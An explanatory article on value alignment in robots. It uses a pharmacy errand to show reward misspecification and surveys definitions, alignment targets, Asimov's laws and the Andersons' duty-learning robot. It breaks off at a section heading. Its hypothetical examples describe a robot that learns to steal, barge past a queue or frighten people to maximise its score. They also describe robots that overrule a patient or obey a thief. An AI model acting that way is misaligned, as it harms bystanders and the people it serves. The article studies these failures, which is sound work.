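# Value alignment in robotics: what it means for a robot to act in line with human values

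## Why does a robot that does its task well still need human values?

Value alignment in robotics is the study of how to make robots act on what people care about, not only on their literal instructions. The field is part robotics and part artificial intelligence (AI), and its researchers turn to moral philosophy when they have to specify what people care about. They do not agree on an exact definition, but broadly, a robot is aligned when its goals and conduct agree with human values.

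A robot here means a physical machine that senses its surroundings, acts on them, and makes some of its own decisions. Industry uses the word more loosely. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) follows an official standard that defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", and such an arm can repeat one weld all day without deciding anything.

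A machine that makes no decisions doesn't need values. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, gives the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example. Its designers want a clean floor, and the machine follows a procedure that usually produces one. If a kitten leaves a mess on the carpet, the Roomba smears it around the living room, and the remedy is a better procedure. The problem is harder when designers give a machine a goal and let it work out how to achieve it. Conn imagines a domestic robot that is told to cook a high-protein dinner in a house with no meat and cooks the cat.

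### Learning a task from a score

Engineers call any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal an agent, whether it has a body or exists only in a simulation. At each moment the agent is in a state, which is the part of its situation that matters for its next choice, such as being at the pharmacy door with no medicine in hand. It can then take one of several actions. In their lecture slides, Sutton and Barto allow actions as small as sending a voltage to a motor and as large as accepting a job offer. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

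A designer could write the policy by hand, but in reinforcement learning the agent works it out by trial and error, guided by a reward function, which gives a numerical score for how good each outcome or action is. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a set of notes on the textbook, identifies two distinguishing features of the method. Nobody tells the learner which actions to take, so it has to discover the good ones by trying them. Rewards may also come late, because an action can affect the next situation and, through it, all later rewards. For example, a robot that is rewarded only when it returns from the shop has to work out which of its earlier steps led to the reward.

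The designer therefore has to express everything they want through that one number. Sutton and Barto say that a single number may not be an adequate notion of a goal, but that it is "surprisingly flexible". They also advise that a goal should specify what we want to achieve, not how to achieve it. This is good engineering advice because it leaves the learner free to find solutions the designer never thought of. But much of what people care about is how the goal is achieved.

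### Preferences, values and norms

A preference is one person's ranking of one option above another. A robot could learn that someone prefers coffee to tea by watching them choose coffee every morning. This preference has little moral importance, and a neighbour may have the opposite one.

Values are things people consider important and use to judge conduct, including their own. Honesty, privacy and loyalty to an animal in one's care are all values. The robot in Conn's kitchen does not account for that loyalty. The owner would think it wrong to serve a cat stew, which is more than a preference like the one she might have for chicken over beef.

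A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a particular setting. The usual example is waiting in line, which people are expected to do in a pharmacy but not at their own fridge. A person can follow a norm even if they dislike it. Norms, preferences and values often differ. A customer in a hurry would prefer to go straight to the counter, but the norm is to stand behind the others. If he values fairness, he may think the norm is a good one even though it delays him.

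People rarely state the values they expect others to follow when they ask for something. For example, someone who sends a neighbour out for medicine doesn't add that the neighbour should buy it rather than steal it.

### The pharmacy errand

A robot goes to fill a prescription for a person who is too ill to leave the house. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology built Quixote, a system that derives rewards from stories, around this errand. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) lists what the robot might do at the pharmacy: rob it and run, deal politely with the pharmacists, or wait in line. *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016) describes a reward under which robbery scores highest. The designer gives a large reward for getting the medicine and subtracts a little for every action, which looks like a reasonable way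 to encourage speed.

In a hypothetical example, a robot earns 100 points for returning with medicine and loses 1 point per step. Stealing the medicine takes 8 steps and scores 100 − 8 = 92, while queuing and paying takes 15 steps and scores 100 − 15 = 85, so a robot that learns to score well will steal.

The robot learns to snatch the medicine without anything like malice. In early trials it makes mistakes and mostly loses points. Eventually a trial ends with the robot holding the medicine, and it starts to favour the actions that led to that result. If it got the medicine by queuing, it may queue for a while. But it keeps exploring, and once it has snatched the box and scored 92 points, its policy shifts towards snatching, because no other route in the example scores as well.

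The learning method isn't to blame for this, because a worse learner would have behaved better. A robot that never discovered theft would settle at 85 points and look like a well-behaved customer, but improving its learning would lead it to steal.

Changing the size of the numbers doesn't help either. With a prize of 1,000 points, stealing scores 992 and paying scores 985. With a prize of 100 points and a penalty of 0.01 points per step, the scores are 99.92 and 99.85. Both routes earn the same prize and differ only in length, so stealing leads by 7*c* for any per-step penalty *c* above zero. If *c* is zero, the two tie at 100, and the robot has no reason to prefer paying over stealing.

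If the robot loses 10 points for leaving without paying, the score for stealing drops to 82, while the score for buying stays at 85. With the same learning algorithm, the robot now learns to buy instead of steal, so the fault was in the reward.

The repair is narrow, though. Suppose the robot can also shove its way to the front of the queue and pay in a total of 11 steps.

| Route | Steps | Score under the original reward | Score with 10 points off for not paying |
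|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the medicine | 8 | 92 | 82 |
| Push in front and pay | 11 | 89 | 89 |
| Queue and pay | 15 | 85 | 85 |

The designer has stopped the theft and got a robot that barges past sick people. A penalty for pushing in would deal with that, until someone notices that the robot can frighten the queue away, and so on down a list that has no obvious end. (Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the famous attempt at a short list.)

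Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the general point mathematically in a statement that appears in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. In the errand, the designer scored only possession of the medicine and the number of steps, so the robot's solution could disregard payment, the order of the queue and the pharmacist's safety. Unscored variables do sometimes end up at harmless values. In an empty shop with a self-service till, for example, the quickest route might happen to include paying.

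*Learning from Stories*, by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, sets the errand in Pharmacy World, a simulated grid that an agent moves around. Theft is possible there only because somebody made it possible, so the example supports an argument about rewards but gives no estimate of how often real robots misbehave. In a simulation, the designer could prevent theft by deleting the action "steal". That is much harder with a physical arm, which makes the same movement to lift a box off the counter whether or not anyone has paid for it.

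### Wiener's warning and King Midas

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Cybernetics*, raised this worry in a lecture in December 1959, before any robot could have run the errand. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), starts from programs that played checkers and improved with practice. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener took this as evidence that machines can escape their makers' effective control without being more intelligent than their makers overall.

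Wiener's examples resemble the pharmacy errand. In one, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and may go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a military machine trains on a war game whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, and it may find a policy that wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. He concluded that people had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose ...".

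Wiener's statement applies to machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started them, because the action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to gather the necessary information in time. The danger comes from a wrong purpose combined with a late correction. A factory owner who counted his bottles every evening could have lived with a badly chosen purpose, because he would have noticed the problem early enough to correct it.

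Russell prefers the story of King Midas, who wanted to be rich and asked that everything he touched turn to gold. His food and his family turned to gold as well. *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Russell describing a robot that pursues its objective brilliantly but causes a disaster "because it's the wrong objective". The story adds to Wiener's factory example because Midas chose the words himself and meant them. People can be wrong about what they want, so Russell treats a request as evidence of a person's wishes, not the final truth about them. Anca Dragan, his colleague at Berkeley, does not expect robots to revolt and told Conn that "they'll just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do".

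### What a body changes

A program that trades shares can also have the wrong objective, but a robot's mistakes have physical effects, many of them permanent. A reader can delete a bad paragraph from a chatbot, but if a robot knocks over an elderly patient and breaks her hip, no later correction undoes the fall. The difference is one of degree, since software can also wipe a database or send money to the wrong account. Still, almost everything a robot does moves an object or brings the robot near a person. This also limits learning by trial and error, because a robot that must try an action to discover its score can't safely practise in a real pharmacy.

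A robot's actions also affect bystanders. The patient who sends the robot on the errand has agreed to have one, but the pharmacist and the people in the queue have not, and they cannot opt out. All the harm from the theft falls on them, while the patient gets the medicine seven steps sooner. A robot could satisfy every preference of its owner and still be a danger to everyone else in the shop. According to the International Federation of Robotics, robots increasingly work alongside people in factories and service settings, and the autonomy that AI gives them makes testing and human oversight more complex.

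Small error rates also add up. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, describe a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time, which they call a technical feat. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day. Those mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. By the same arithmetic, 99.99% reliability still leaves one mistake a day, and one mistake a year would require about 99.99997%. Most of these mistakes would presumably be trivial, such as dropping a spoon or needing a second try at a door handle, but these figures don't distinguish them from serious ones.

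This measure also counts only failures to act as intended. A robot that follows the 92-point policy without error has a perfect record, even though it robs the pharmacy every time. Better hardware and control reduce the 100 daily mistakes, but they don't stop the robot from stealing and may help it steal more smoothly.

Few robots could attempt the errand today. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) puts the stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025. Rachman and colleagues note that most deployed robots are single-purpose industrial machines doing repetitive work, while the more versatile AI robots "remain glitchy". *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, but only about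 7,000 full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use. Most current applications of humanoids are specialised and often need a remote human operator.

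## What does it mean to say that a robot is aligned, and with whose values?

Under the broad definition of alignment as agreement with human values, a robot that steals the medicine is misaligned. The definition doesn't make clear whether a robot is aligned if it acts honestly but drops the bottle on the way home, or if its owner and her daughter want different things. Researchers often leave such points open. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2025) reviewed 172 research articles and found that most researchers share a rough idea of value alignment but define it in diverse and often shallow ways, if they define it at all.

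### Four definitions

In a 2016 Georgia Tech paper, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, who built Quixote, defined value alignment very strictly, as a property of an agent that "can only pursue goals that are beneficial to humans". A robot that has never pursued a harmful goal still fails this definition if it could pursue one. Riedl and Harrison add that successful alignment should also rule out behaviour that harms people unintentionally. This condition is much harder to meet, because a robot with beneficial goals can still injure someone by accident, for example by tripping over a child.

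The Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines that came out of a meeting of AI researchers, include one on value alignment. As Conn quotes it, the principle requires that the goals and conduct of highly autonomous systems "can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they run. Some signatories disagreed with the wording. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal thought "assured" was too strong, because perfect alignment may be out of reach, and suggested something like "we'll do our best". That would change the principle a good deal, because a robot that acted against human values could still comply if its makers had tried hard to align it. Toby Walsh, another signatory, would drop "highly" so that the principle also covered simple autonomous machines.

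Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, turn the idea into arithmetic. They score norms instead of robots, on the grounds that norms govern behaviour. Their world is a set of states connected by actions. For any two states, a person has a number between −1 and 1, written Prf, for how much she prefers the later state to the earlier one with respect to a single value such as honesty. A norm changes what an action leads to. For example, payday normally adds a full salary to your money, but under a norm that imposes a 20% tax, the same action adds only 80% of it. To find how well a norm *n* fits a value *v*, they take every path through the world as the norm has reshaped it and average the preferences over all the steps:

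Algn(*n*, *v*) = [sum of Prf(state before, state after) over every step of every path] ÷ [total number of steps in all paths]

A positive result means that the norm is aligned with the value, and a negative result means that it is misaligned.

A simple world might have two states. In the first, the box is on the counter and the till is empty. In the second, the robot holds the box and the money is in the till. Under the norm that goods change hands only for payment, the action "take the box" leads from the first state to the second. If the pharmacist rates this change at +0.5 for honesty, the norm's alignment with honesty is 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5, because there is one path with one step. Under a different norm that lets customers leave without paying, the same action leads to a state where the box is gone and the till is still empty. If she rates that change at −0.9, the new norm's alignment is −0.9.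 Sierra and colleagues call the difference between the two, 0.5 − (−0.9) = 1.4, relative alignment.

On the full errand, queuing and paying takes 15 steps. If 14 of them don't affect honesty and the payment adds 0.5, the alignment is the average, 0.5 ÷ 15, or about 0.033. A norm that also lets the robot push in front shortens the path to 11 steps and scores 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.045, so it counts as better aligned with honesty merely because it is quicker. Sierra and colleagues call the formula an initial proposal and also offer a version that samples paths of a fixed length. If both paths run to 20 steps and the extra steps are neutral, each norm scores 0.025.

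The score also depends on whose preferences are used. An owner who doesn't care about honesty would rate every step at 0, so for him the payment norm has no alignment with honesty.

McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents, rather than a property or a score. The process aims to express abstract values and put them into practice in diverse contexts. It has to manage the cognitive limits of both humans and agents and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. Manufacturers can't finish this process at the factory, because a patient's circumstances will change and her values may change too.

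The definition comes from a particular slice of the literature. McKinlay and colleagues searched one database for English-language computer science papers up to November 2023, and a single person did the coding, which means labelling passages by topic and grouping the labels into themes. Of the 172 articles, the review covered only 85 in full and set aside those mainly about governance or the moral status of machines. The balancing of groups therefore appears in the definition, but much of the work on who should do the balancing was outside the full analysis. (Some of the papers also define alignment as a match between the robot's objective and the person's, which is the usual definition in reward learning.)

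### What should the robot be aligned with?

"Human values" can mean many things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things a robot could be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The robot would carry out the errand differently depending on which of these it followed.

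Suppose the patient tells the robot, "Get my medicine as fast as you can." A robot aligned with her instructions steals it, because that is the fastest way. A robot aligned with her expressed intentions works out that she meant "buy it". To do this, it needs to know many things she never mentioned, such as what a shop is and how people expect customers to behave. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on the gap between instructions and intentions, but he doesn't think closing it is enough for alignment, because intentions can be mistaken or wicked. If the patient intends to take the tablets with another drug that makes them dangerous, a robot perfectly aligned with her intentions will help her do it.

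Revealed preferences are the preferences a person's behaviour shows. The robot watches the patient for some months, notices that she buys branded tablets and cigarettes, and brings back both. Many reward functions would explain the same shopping, so the robot may infer the wrong one. It also learns little from her behaviour about rare situations. If she has never run out of insulin, it has never seen what she does when that happens. Gabriel, citing the economist Amartya Sen, points out that people also adapt to hardship. A patient who for years could afford only half doses may keep choosing them, so the robot will continue to bring her too little.

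Her informed preferences are what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. A robot that follows them buys a cheaper tablet with the same active ingredient, because she would choose it if she knew about it. But the robot has to guess what she would choose if she were better informed, and it can no longer settle the matter by observing her. Better information also doesn't remove malice. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed and good at choosing means while pursuing any end at all.

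A robot aligned with a person's interests does what is objectively best for her, so it does not get her cigarettes, which would harm her. But if she needs medicine and is short of money, getting it free is better for her than paying, so the robot may have reason to steal it. As Gabriel writes, "stealing may be in my interest, but I am not entitled to steal".

The last option is to align the robot with values, so that it does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". It queues and pays, but it can still give weight to her wishes and her health, because a moral principle can settle when each counts. Gabriel's example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they like unless they harm someone else. On the errand, that would allow the cigarettes and forbid the theft. Gabriel prefers this target, though he admits that it leaves open which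 principles to use and who may choose them. Because people reasonably disagree about morality, he looks for a fair way to choose principles they could all endorse, rather than trying to discover the true moral theory and install it.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's account of values as too vague for an engineer to use, and instead defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". If the patient picks a pharmacy because it is nearby, her criterion is instrumental. If she picks it because the pharmacist is kind to poor customers, and she cares about kindness for its own sake, she has shown a value, and an engineer can ask her about it. This definition is easier to apply, but unlike Gabriel's, it does not distinguish good criteria from bad ones. A bigot who chooses his pharmacist by race may also be using a criterion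 that is not merely instrumental, and the definition would then count it as a value.

### Testing the definitions on four robots

The differences between the definitions show up best in awkward cases.

In the first case, the pharmacy admits customers one at a time and keeps its stock behind a hatch that opens only on payment. A robot with the original reward, under which theft scores highest, queues and pays because nothing else works. In the second, an obedient robot robs an ordinary pharmacy because its owner told it to and meant it. In the third, a robot buys the medicine but drops it on the steps on the way home. In the fourth, the patient wants the robot to keep her prescriptions private, but her daughter, who shares the house and paid for the robot, wants to know everything it fetches.

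| Robot | Only beneficial goals | Assured goals and behaviour | Norm aligned with a value | Ongoing process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot steal | Depends on what "can" covers | Fails once it visits another shop | The payment norm passes and the robot gets no score | Fails, since it applies no values |
| Obeys a thief | Fails | Fails, unless the owner's values are enough | Depends on whose preferences count | Fails, since nobody weighed the pharmacist's claims |
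| Drops the medicine | Passes on its goal | Passes on its goal, doubtful on behaviour | The norm can pass, with a lower score if drops are common | Can pass |
| Serves a divided household | No verdict | No verdict | Depends on how the scores are combined | Requires a balance but gives no rule for it |

The robot at the hatch behaves perfectly, but most people would still hesitate to call it aligned. It meets Riedl and Harrison's definition if "can" means what the robot can do in this shop. But they call alignment a property of the agent, and the same agent will learn to steal if somebody sends it to a shop with an open counter. The stricter reading, which also counts what the robot can do elsewhere, therefore seems right. Sierra and colleagues' model cannot identify this problem, because the world in it changes only through permitted events and actions that comply with the rules. The pharmacist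 still has good reason to want a hatch, since it protects her from both badly aligned robots and human thieves.

The thief's robot shows that obedience is not the same as alignment. It satisfies its owner's instructions, intentions and revealed preferences, and if the owner knows what he is doing, his informed preferences too. So a robot that robs a pharmacy could count as aligned on four of Gabriel's six targets. A robot that avoids this has to refuse some orders, but one that refuses anything suspicious may not collect strong painkillers for a patient who needs them.

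Most people would blame the dropped bottle on a poor gripper. That is a failure of competence, since teaching the robot more about honesty wouldn't help. If the broken glass cuts a neighbour, it is also a failure of physical safety. A robot can also violate someone's values without injuring anyone, for example by gently handing the box to the wrong neighbour with the patient's name and diagnosis on the label, which betrays the patient's privacy. But competence and values overlap. If the robot had good evidence that its grip was weak and still carried a glass bottle over a stone step, it took a risk with someone else's medicine, and how much risk is acceptable depends on values.

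### Does an aligned robot have to be a moral agent?

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor divided ethical agents into four kinds. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions help or harm people, so every pharmacy robot is at least an ethical-impact agent. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its makers designed it to, like a cash machine built to pay out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and reasons with them. On the errand, it would have some internal representation of theft and could work out that leaving without paying is theft. A full ethical agent has consciousness, intentions and free will, as we assume an ordinary adult does.

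The robot at the hatch isn't an implicit ethical agent, because the restraint is built into the building rather than the robot. An implicit agent could meet most of the definitions above if its designers foresaw the situations it encounters. Explicit reasoning should help in situations they didn't foresee, though a robot that can reason about theft can also reach the wrong conclusion.

Making a robot a full moral agent would not guarantee that it was aligned. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) define a moral agent as one that chooses to let moral standards guide its actions and can be held responsible when it neglects its duties. They doubt that anyone can build such a machine, and add that even if someone did, its values might differ from ours. People are full moral agents, yet pharmacies lock up their drugs because some people would steal them. The paper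 also makes the broader claim that full alignment is impossible, but the distinction between alignment and moral agency does not depend on that claim.

### Owner, household, bystander, society

The definitions handle the daughter's dispute with the patient worst, because "beneficial to humans" and "human values" both sound as though humans were a single party. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses whether AI assistants in general should consider only the user or also other people they affect. With a robot, those people can include others standing in the same queue as the user.

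Sierra and colleagues' method for groups combines the preferences of several people over several values. The result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the household considers a norm under which the robot takes over from the daughter the job of fetching and looking after the medicine. Each woman scores the change for privacy and for safety.

| | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | +0.8 (her daughter stops seeing the prescriptions) | −0.4 (the robot might bring the wrong box) |
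| Daughter | −0.4 (a camera now moves around her home) | +0.8 (the robot never forgets a dose) |

Suppose the household judges a norm by its worst score across the two values, and averages across people. If it takes each woman's worst score first, both are −0.4, so the average is −0.4. If it first averages the two women's scores for each value, privacy and safety both come to +0.2, so the worst score is +0.2. The household would reject the norm in the first case and approve it in the second, using the same four scores. Plain averages give +0.2 in either order, an advantage that Sierra and colleagues note. But averaging can also hide a serious loss to one person behind a larger gain to another, so the choice of method is itself a moral choice.

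In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) sort values into layers before anyone combines them. They study proactive robots, which decide for themselves what needs doing. They argue that because such a robot has no assigned task to be judged by, alignment with the user's values becomes its central objective. Some of those values are universal, such as basic morality. Others are cultural, such as vegetarianism, or belong to the household, such as whether people wear shoes indoors. The rest are individual preferences. On the errand, the ban on theft would be universal and the rules of queuing partly cultural. A household might have a rule about who opens the pharmacy bag, and the brand of tablet would be the patient's preference.

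The layers help with the easy conflicts. For example, the patient's hurry should not override the ban on theft. But her dispute with her daughter falls within the household layer, where the scheme sets no priorities. Patel and Chernova accept that a robot may need some hierarchy of control or ownership, and that relatives, caregivers, doctors and the law may add constraints. They put fixed legal and ethical constraints at the top. They call the choice between a caregiver's wish to protect the patient and the patient's own preferences a genuine ethical problem, and do not try to solve it.

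Patel and Chernova consider this kind of alignment harder than the usual kind, because the robot has to work out what the task is as well as how to do it. They think having a body helps, though, because a robot in one particular home has a much narrower scope than a general-purpose chatbot and can model its users' values closely. Their own results give reason for caution about how close that model can be. In simulated homes, where a language model played a resident who reacted to the robot, their system saved the resident a net 17.7% of her actions. An earlier system created about 160 extra actions for every 100 she would have performed alone. All of these actions involved moving objects, such as cereal bowls, for a single user. If robots still struggle to predict where a user wants such objects, they are probably some way from closely modelling her views on matters like medical privacy.

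In *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme asked 17 volunteers from northern Italy to design a home robot that takes account of human values. Nine of the 12 designs put an administrator or owner in charge of the robot and made that person responsible for it. Four let other people authorise particular actions, and in two the robot was meant to work out whom to obey from the family hierarchy. When orders conflict, two groups wanted the robot to freeze, and one wanted it to choose whatever does less harm.

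One participant had the better idea that the robot should ask for reasons. If one person tells it to clear the table and another tells it not to, it can ask why, learn that the second person wants another glass of water, and then decide. The same question might help with the daughter. If she wants to see the prescriptions because she fears a dangerous combination of drugs, the robot could offer to warn her about any such combination and keep the rest private. If she simply wants to know, asking will not remove the conflict.

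The volunteers were between 15 and 29 years old, so the study did not include the older patients who might depend on such a robot. Abbo and Belpaeme also found that the participants were largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might not match their own values, and so did not worry about it. Their preference for an owner in charge may be more a first reaction than a settled view.

In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) drew a list of values from 43 publications on social robots, then asked six specialists in philosophy and the ethics of technology to revise it. The final list has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. It underlies the HRI Value Compass, a web tool for researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI). Some of the revisions bear on whose values count. The first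 draft's definition of fairness required a robot to treat everyone equally, while the final version requires it to treat people fairly according to their needs. Under the final version, a robot might be allowed to let a man with a bleeding hand go first in a pharmacy queue.

The list covers bystanders under privacy, since a robot can invade the privacy of people who never agreed to have it around. It is less useful for the other harms that the errand could do them. Abbo and colleagues looked only at healthcare, education and the home, and left out service robots. Of the 43 publications, 24 dealt with healthcare and one with the home, and nearly all came from North America and Western Europe. Abbo and colleagues describe the tool as a simplified aid for spotting values, and it isn't a method for ranking those values or deciding between people. A newer benchmark for household robots, *RobotValues*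 (2026), tests which action a robot chooses when the options favour different values, but its results don't establish which action the robot should choose.

Someone therefore has to choose the robot's values. Van Lier and colleagues use the term "authority selection" for the challenge of determining who may legitimately choose them when it is impractical for everyone to take part. The owner has a good claim to decide matters that affect only her. Her claim is weaker when the robot enters a shared kitchen, and weaker still in a shop full of strangers.

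### Are preferences the right target?

Engineers mostly avoid these questions by aiming at preferences, which they can collect from choices and ratings. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a mistake. They dispute the assumptions that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that a rational agent maximises expected utility (the average score of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood), and that an aligned system satisfies the preferences of its user or the combined preferences of everyone.

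One of their objections is that a single score can represent a person's preferences only if she can compare every pair of options. Suppose the patient can get her medicine tonight from a pharmacist who knows her family, or in three days by post with complete privacy, and she can't rank the two. Now the local pharmacist takes one euro off the price. She prefers the cheaper local option to the original one, but she still can't rank it against the post. No reward function *R* fits these preferences. If the lack of a ranking means that *R*(local) = *R*(post), then *R*(cheaper local) > *R*(local) = *R*(post), and the robot concludes that she prefers the cheaper local option to the post, even though she can't rank them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest scores with several components, or ranges instead of exact scores, because both can leave some options unranked.

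They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so these preferences change with context. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends this argument to the machine's own influence on preferences. If a robot brings the same brand of tablet for a year, the patient may come to prefer it. A system that scores itself on satisfied preferences gets full marks even if it shaped those preferences.

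Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that fit the system's social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A robot on an errand is the patient's assistant, so it should keep her prescriptions private, but it is also a customer in the shop, so it should wait and pay. Under this proposal, the pharmacist has a say in how the robot behaves in her shop, which she would not have if the robot followed only the patient's preferences.

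A defender of preferences can reply that negotiating standards still depends on preferences. The patient and the pharmacist have to prefer one standard to another, and engineers can learn this only from what they say and do. Sierra and colleagues even define values as preferences over states of the world. On this view, the problem is crude data about what one user wants at one moment, and the solution is to ask people how they would prefer robots to treat everyone. Role standards are also vulnerable to well-organised groups, such as an association of pharmacists, which could negotiate rules that suit their members.

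The reply is right that preferences are indispensable evidence, but it doesn't show that they should be the target. The patient may have agreed last year that robots should queue, and tonight, in pain, prefer that hers push in. The robot's designers need a reason to hold it to the agreement despite tonight's wish. The strength of her preferences isn't such a reason, because tonight's may well be stronger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim their argument is decisive, and they accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Choosing between two routes to the pharmacy is probably such a task, unlike deciding what the daughter may know.

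## Can human values be written into a robot as rules?

The most direct way to give a robot values is to write them as rules it must obey. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published the best-known set in his 1942 story "Runaround". Under his First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second Law, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third Law, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

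The robot in "Runaround" gets stuck even though Asimov's laws are short enough for anyone to check and their order of priority seems to settle conflicts in advance. It goes to collect fuel from a pool on Mercury and senses danger there. Its orders draw it towards the pool and the Third Law drives it back, so it runs in circles until a man deliberately walks into danger and the First Law overrides everything else.

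### Undefined harm and a patient who refuses help

Asimov's laws don't define harm. If harm means only bodily injury, a robot on the pharmacy errand can take the medicine without paying and break none of the laws, and it has obeyed the patient's order to fetch it. If harm also includes losing money, the First Law forbids the theft, but paying costs the patient money and queuing keeps her waiting in pain. Every option then harms someone, and the laws give no way to compare the harms. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the medical example of a robot that follows the First Law to the letter and so might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery requires cutting the patient.

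Now suppose the patient falls in her kitchen and forbids the robot to call for help. If she has broken her hip, leaving her on the floor harms her, so the First Law outranks her order and the robot calls an ambulance. But she may only have slipped, and she may fear that another ambulance trip will land her in a care home. If the robot counts her loss of independence as harm, the First Law weighs against both calling and not calling. If it doesn't, the robot may overrule her whenever she takes a risk with her health. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) asks whether a care robot should stop an elderly person from walking around the house because they might fall, as a strict reading of the First Law would require.

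Most people would let a person's wishes outweigh a small risk but not a grave one, and a fixed ranking of laws can't express that. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, propose that care robots use "intelligent disobedience", which means deliberating about decisions with ethical implications instead of simply obeying. Their proposal still leaves open what the robot should weigh and how.

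### The Andersons' robot: duties learned from cases

Asimov's laws are an example of what Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call a top-down approach in their book *Moral Machines*. The designer chooses the principles and turns them into instructions. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from examples or feedback, somewhat as a child does. A hybrid approach combines the two. For instance, the designer may fix the duties in advance and have the machine learn from cases how to weigh them.

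Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to give physical robots moral principles, one by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson and the other by Alan Winfield's own group.

The Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, combined written duties with machine learning. They started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which are obligations a person should meet unless a stronger one overrides them. They took three duties from medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harming her and to promote her welfare. Ross's theory has no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties, so the Andersons had a program learn one.

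The Andersons first used a common hospital dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. For each action, the program receives a number from −2 to +2 for how far the action violates or satisfies each duty. It also receives some cases in which the Andersons believed ethicists agree on the right answer. It then uses inductive logic programming to search for a general principle that fits those answers. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes the result as a relation, supersedes(A1, A2), which holds when action A1 is ethically preferable to action A2.

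This kind of dilemma allowed only 18 distinct cases. The Andersons gave the program four of them, and the principle it learned gave the right answer in the other 14. Under that principle, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or deprive her of a great benefit.

The Andersons then applied the same method to medication reminders and put it on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. A doctor or other overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the drug's greatest benefit and how long the patient would take to lose it. Over time, the robot recalculates how far each duty is satisfied or violated. According to *Machine ethics in Scientific American* (2010), it issues a reminder once its principle favours reminding.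 It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. It might therefore leave a patient alone all day over a missed vitamin tablet but call the overseer within hours over a missed heart drug.

This handles refusal better than Asimov's laws do, because the weight given to a patient's refusal depends on what is at stake. But 14 correct answers out of 14 show only that the principle matched an assumed consensus on one narrow dilemma. The overseer also made much of the difficult judgement in advance by deciding how bad a missed dose would be. A robot with more tasks needs more duties. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons list those of a later eldercare robot, which include looking for signs that the patient is incapacitated and keeping its own battery charged. Someone also has to supply cases with agreed answers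 for when these duties conflict, and ethicists may not agree on what the robot should do if a woman is on the kitchen floor and wants to be left alone.

### Winfield's robot: simulating the consequences

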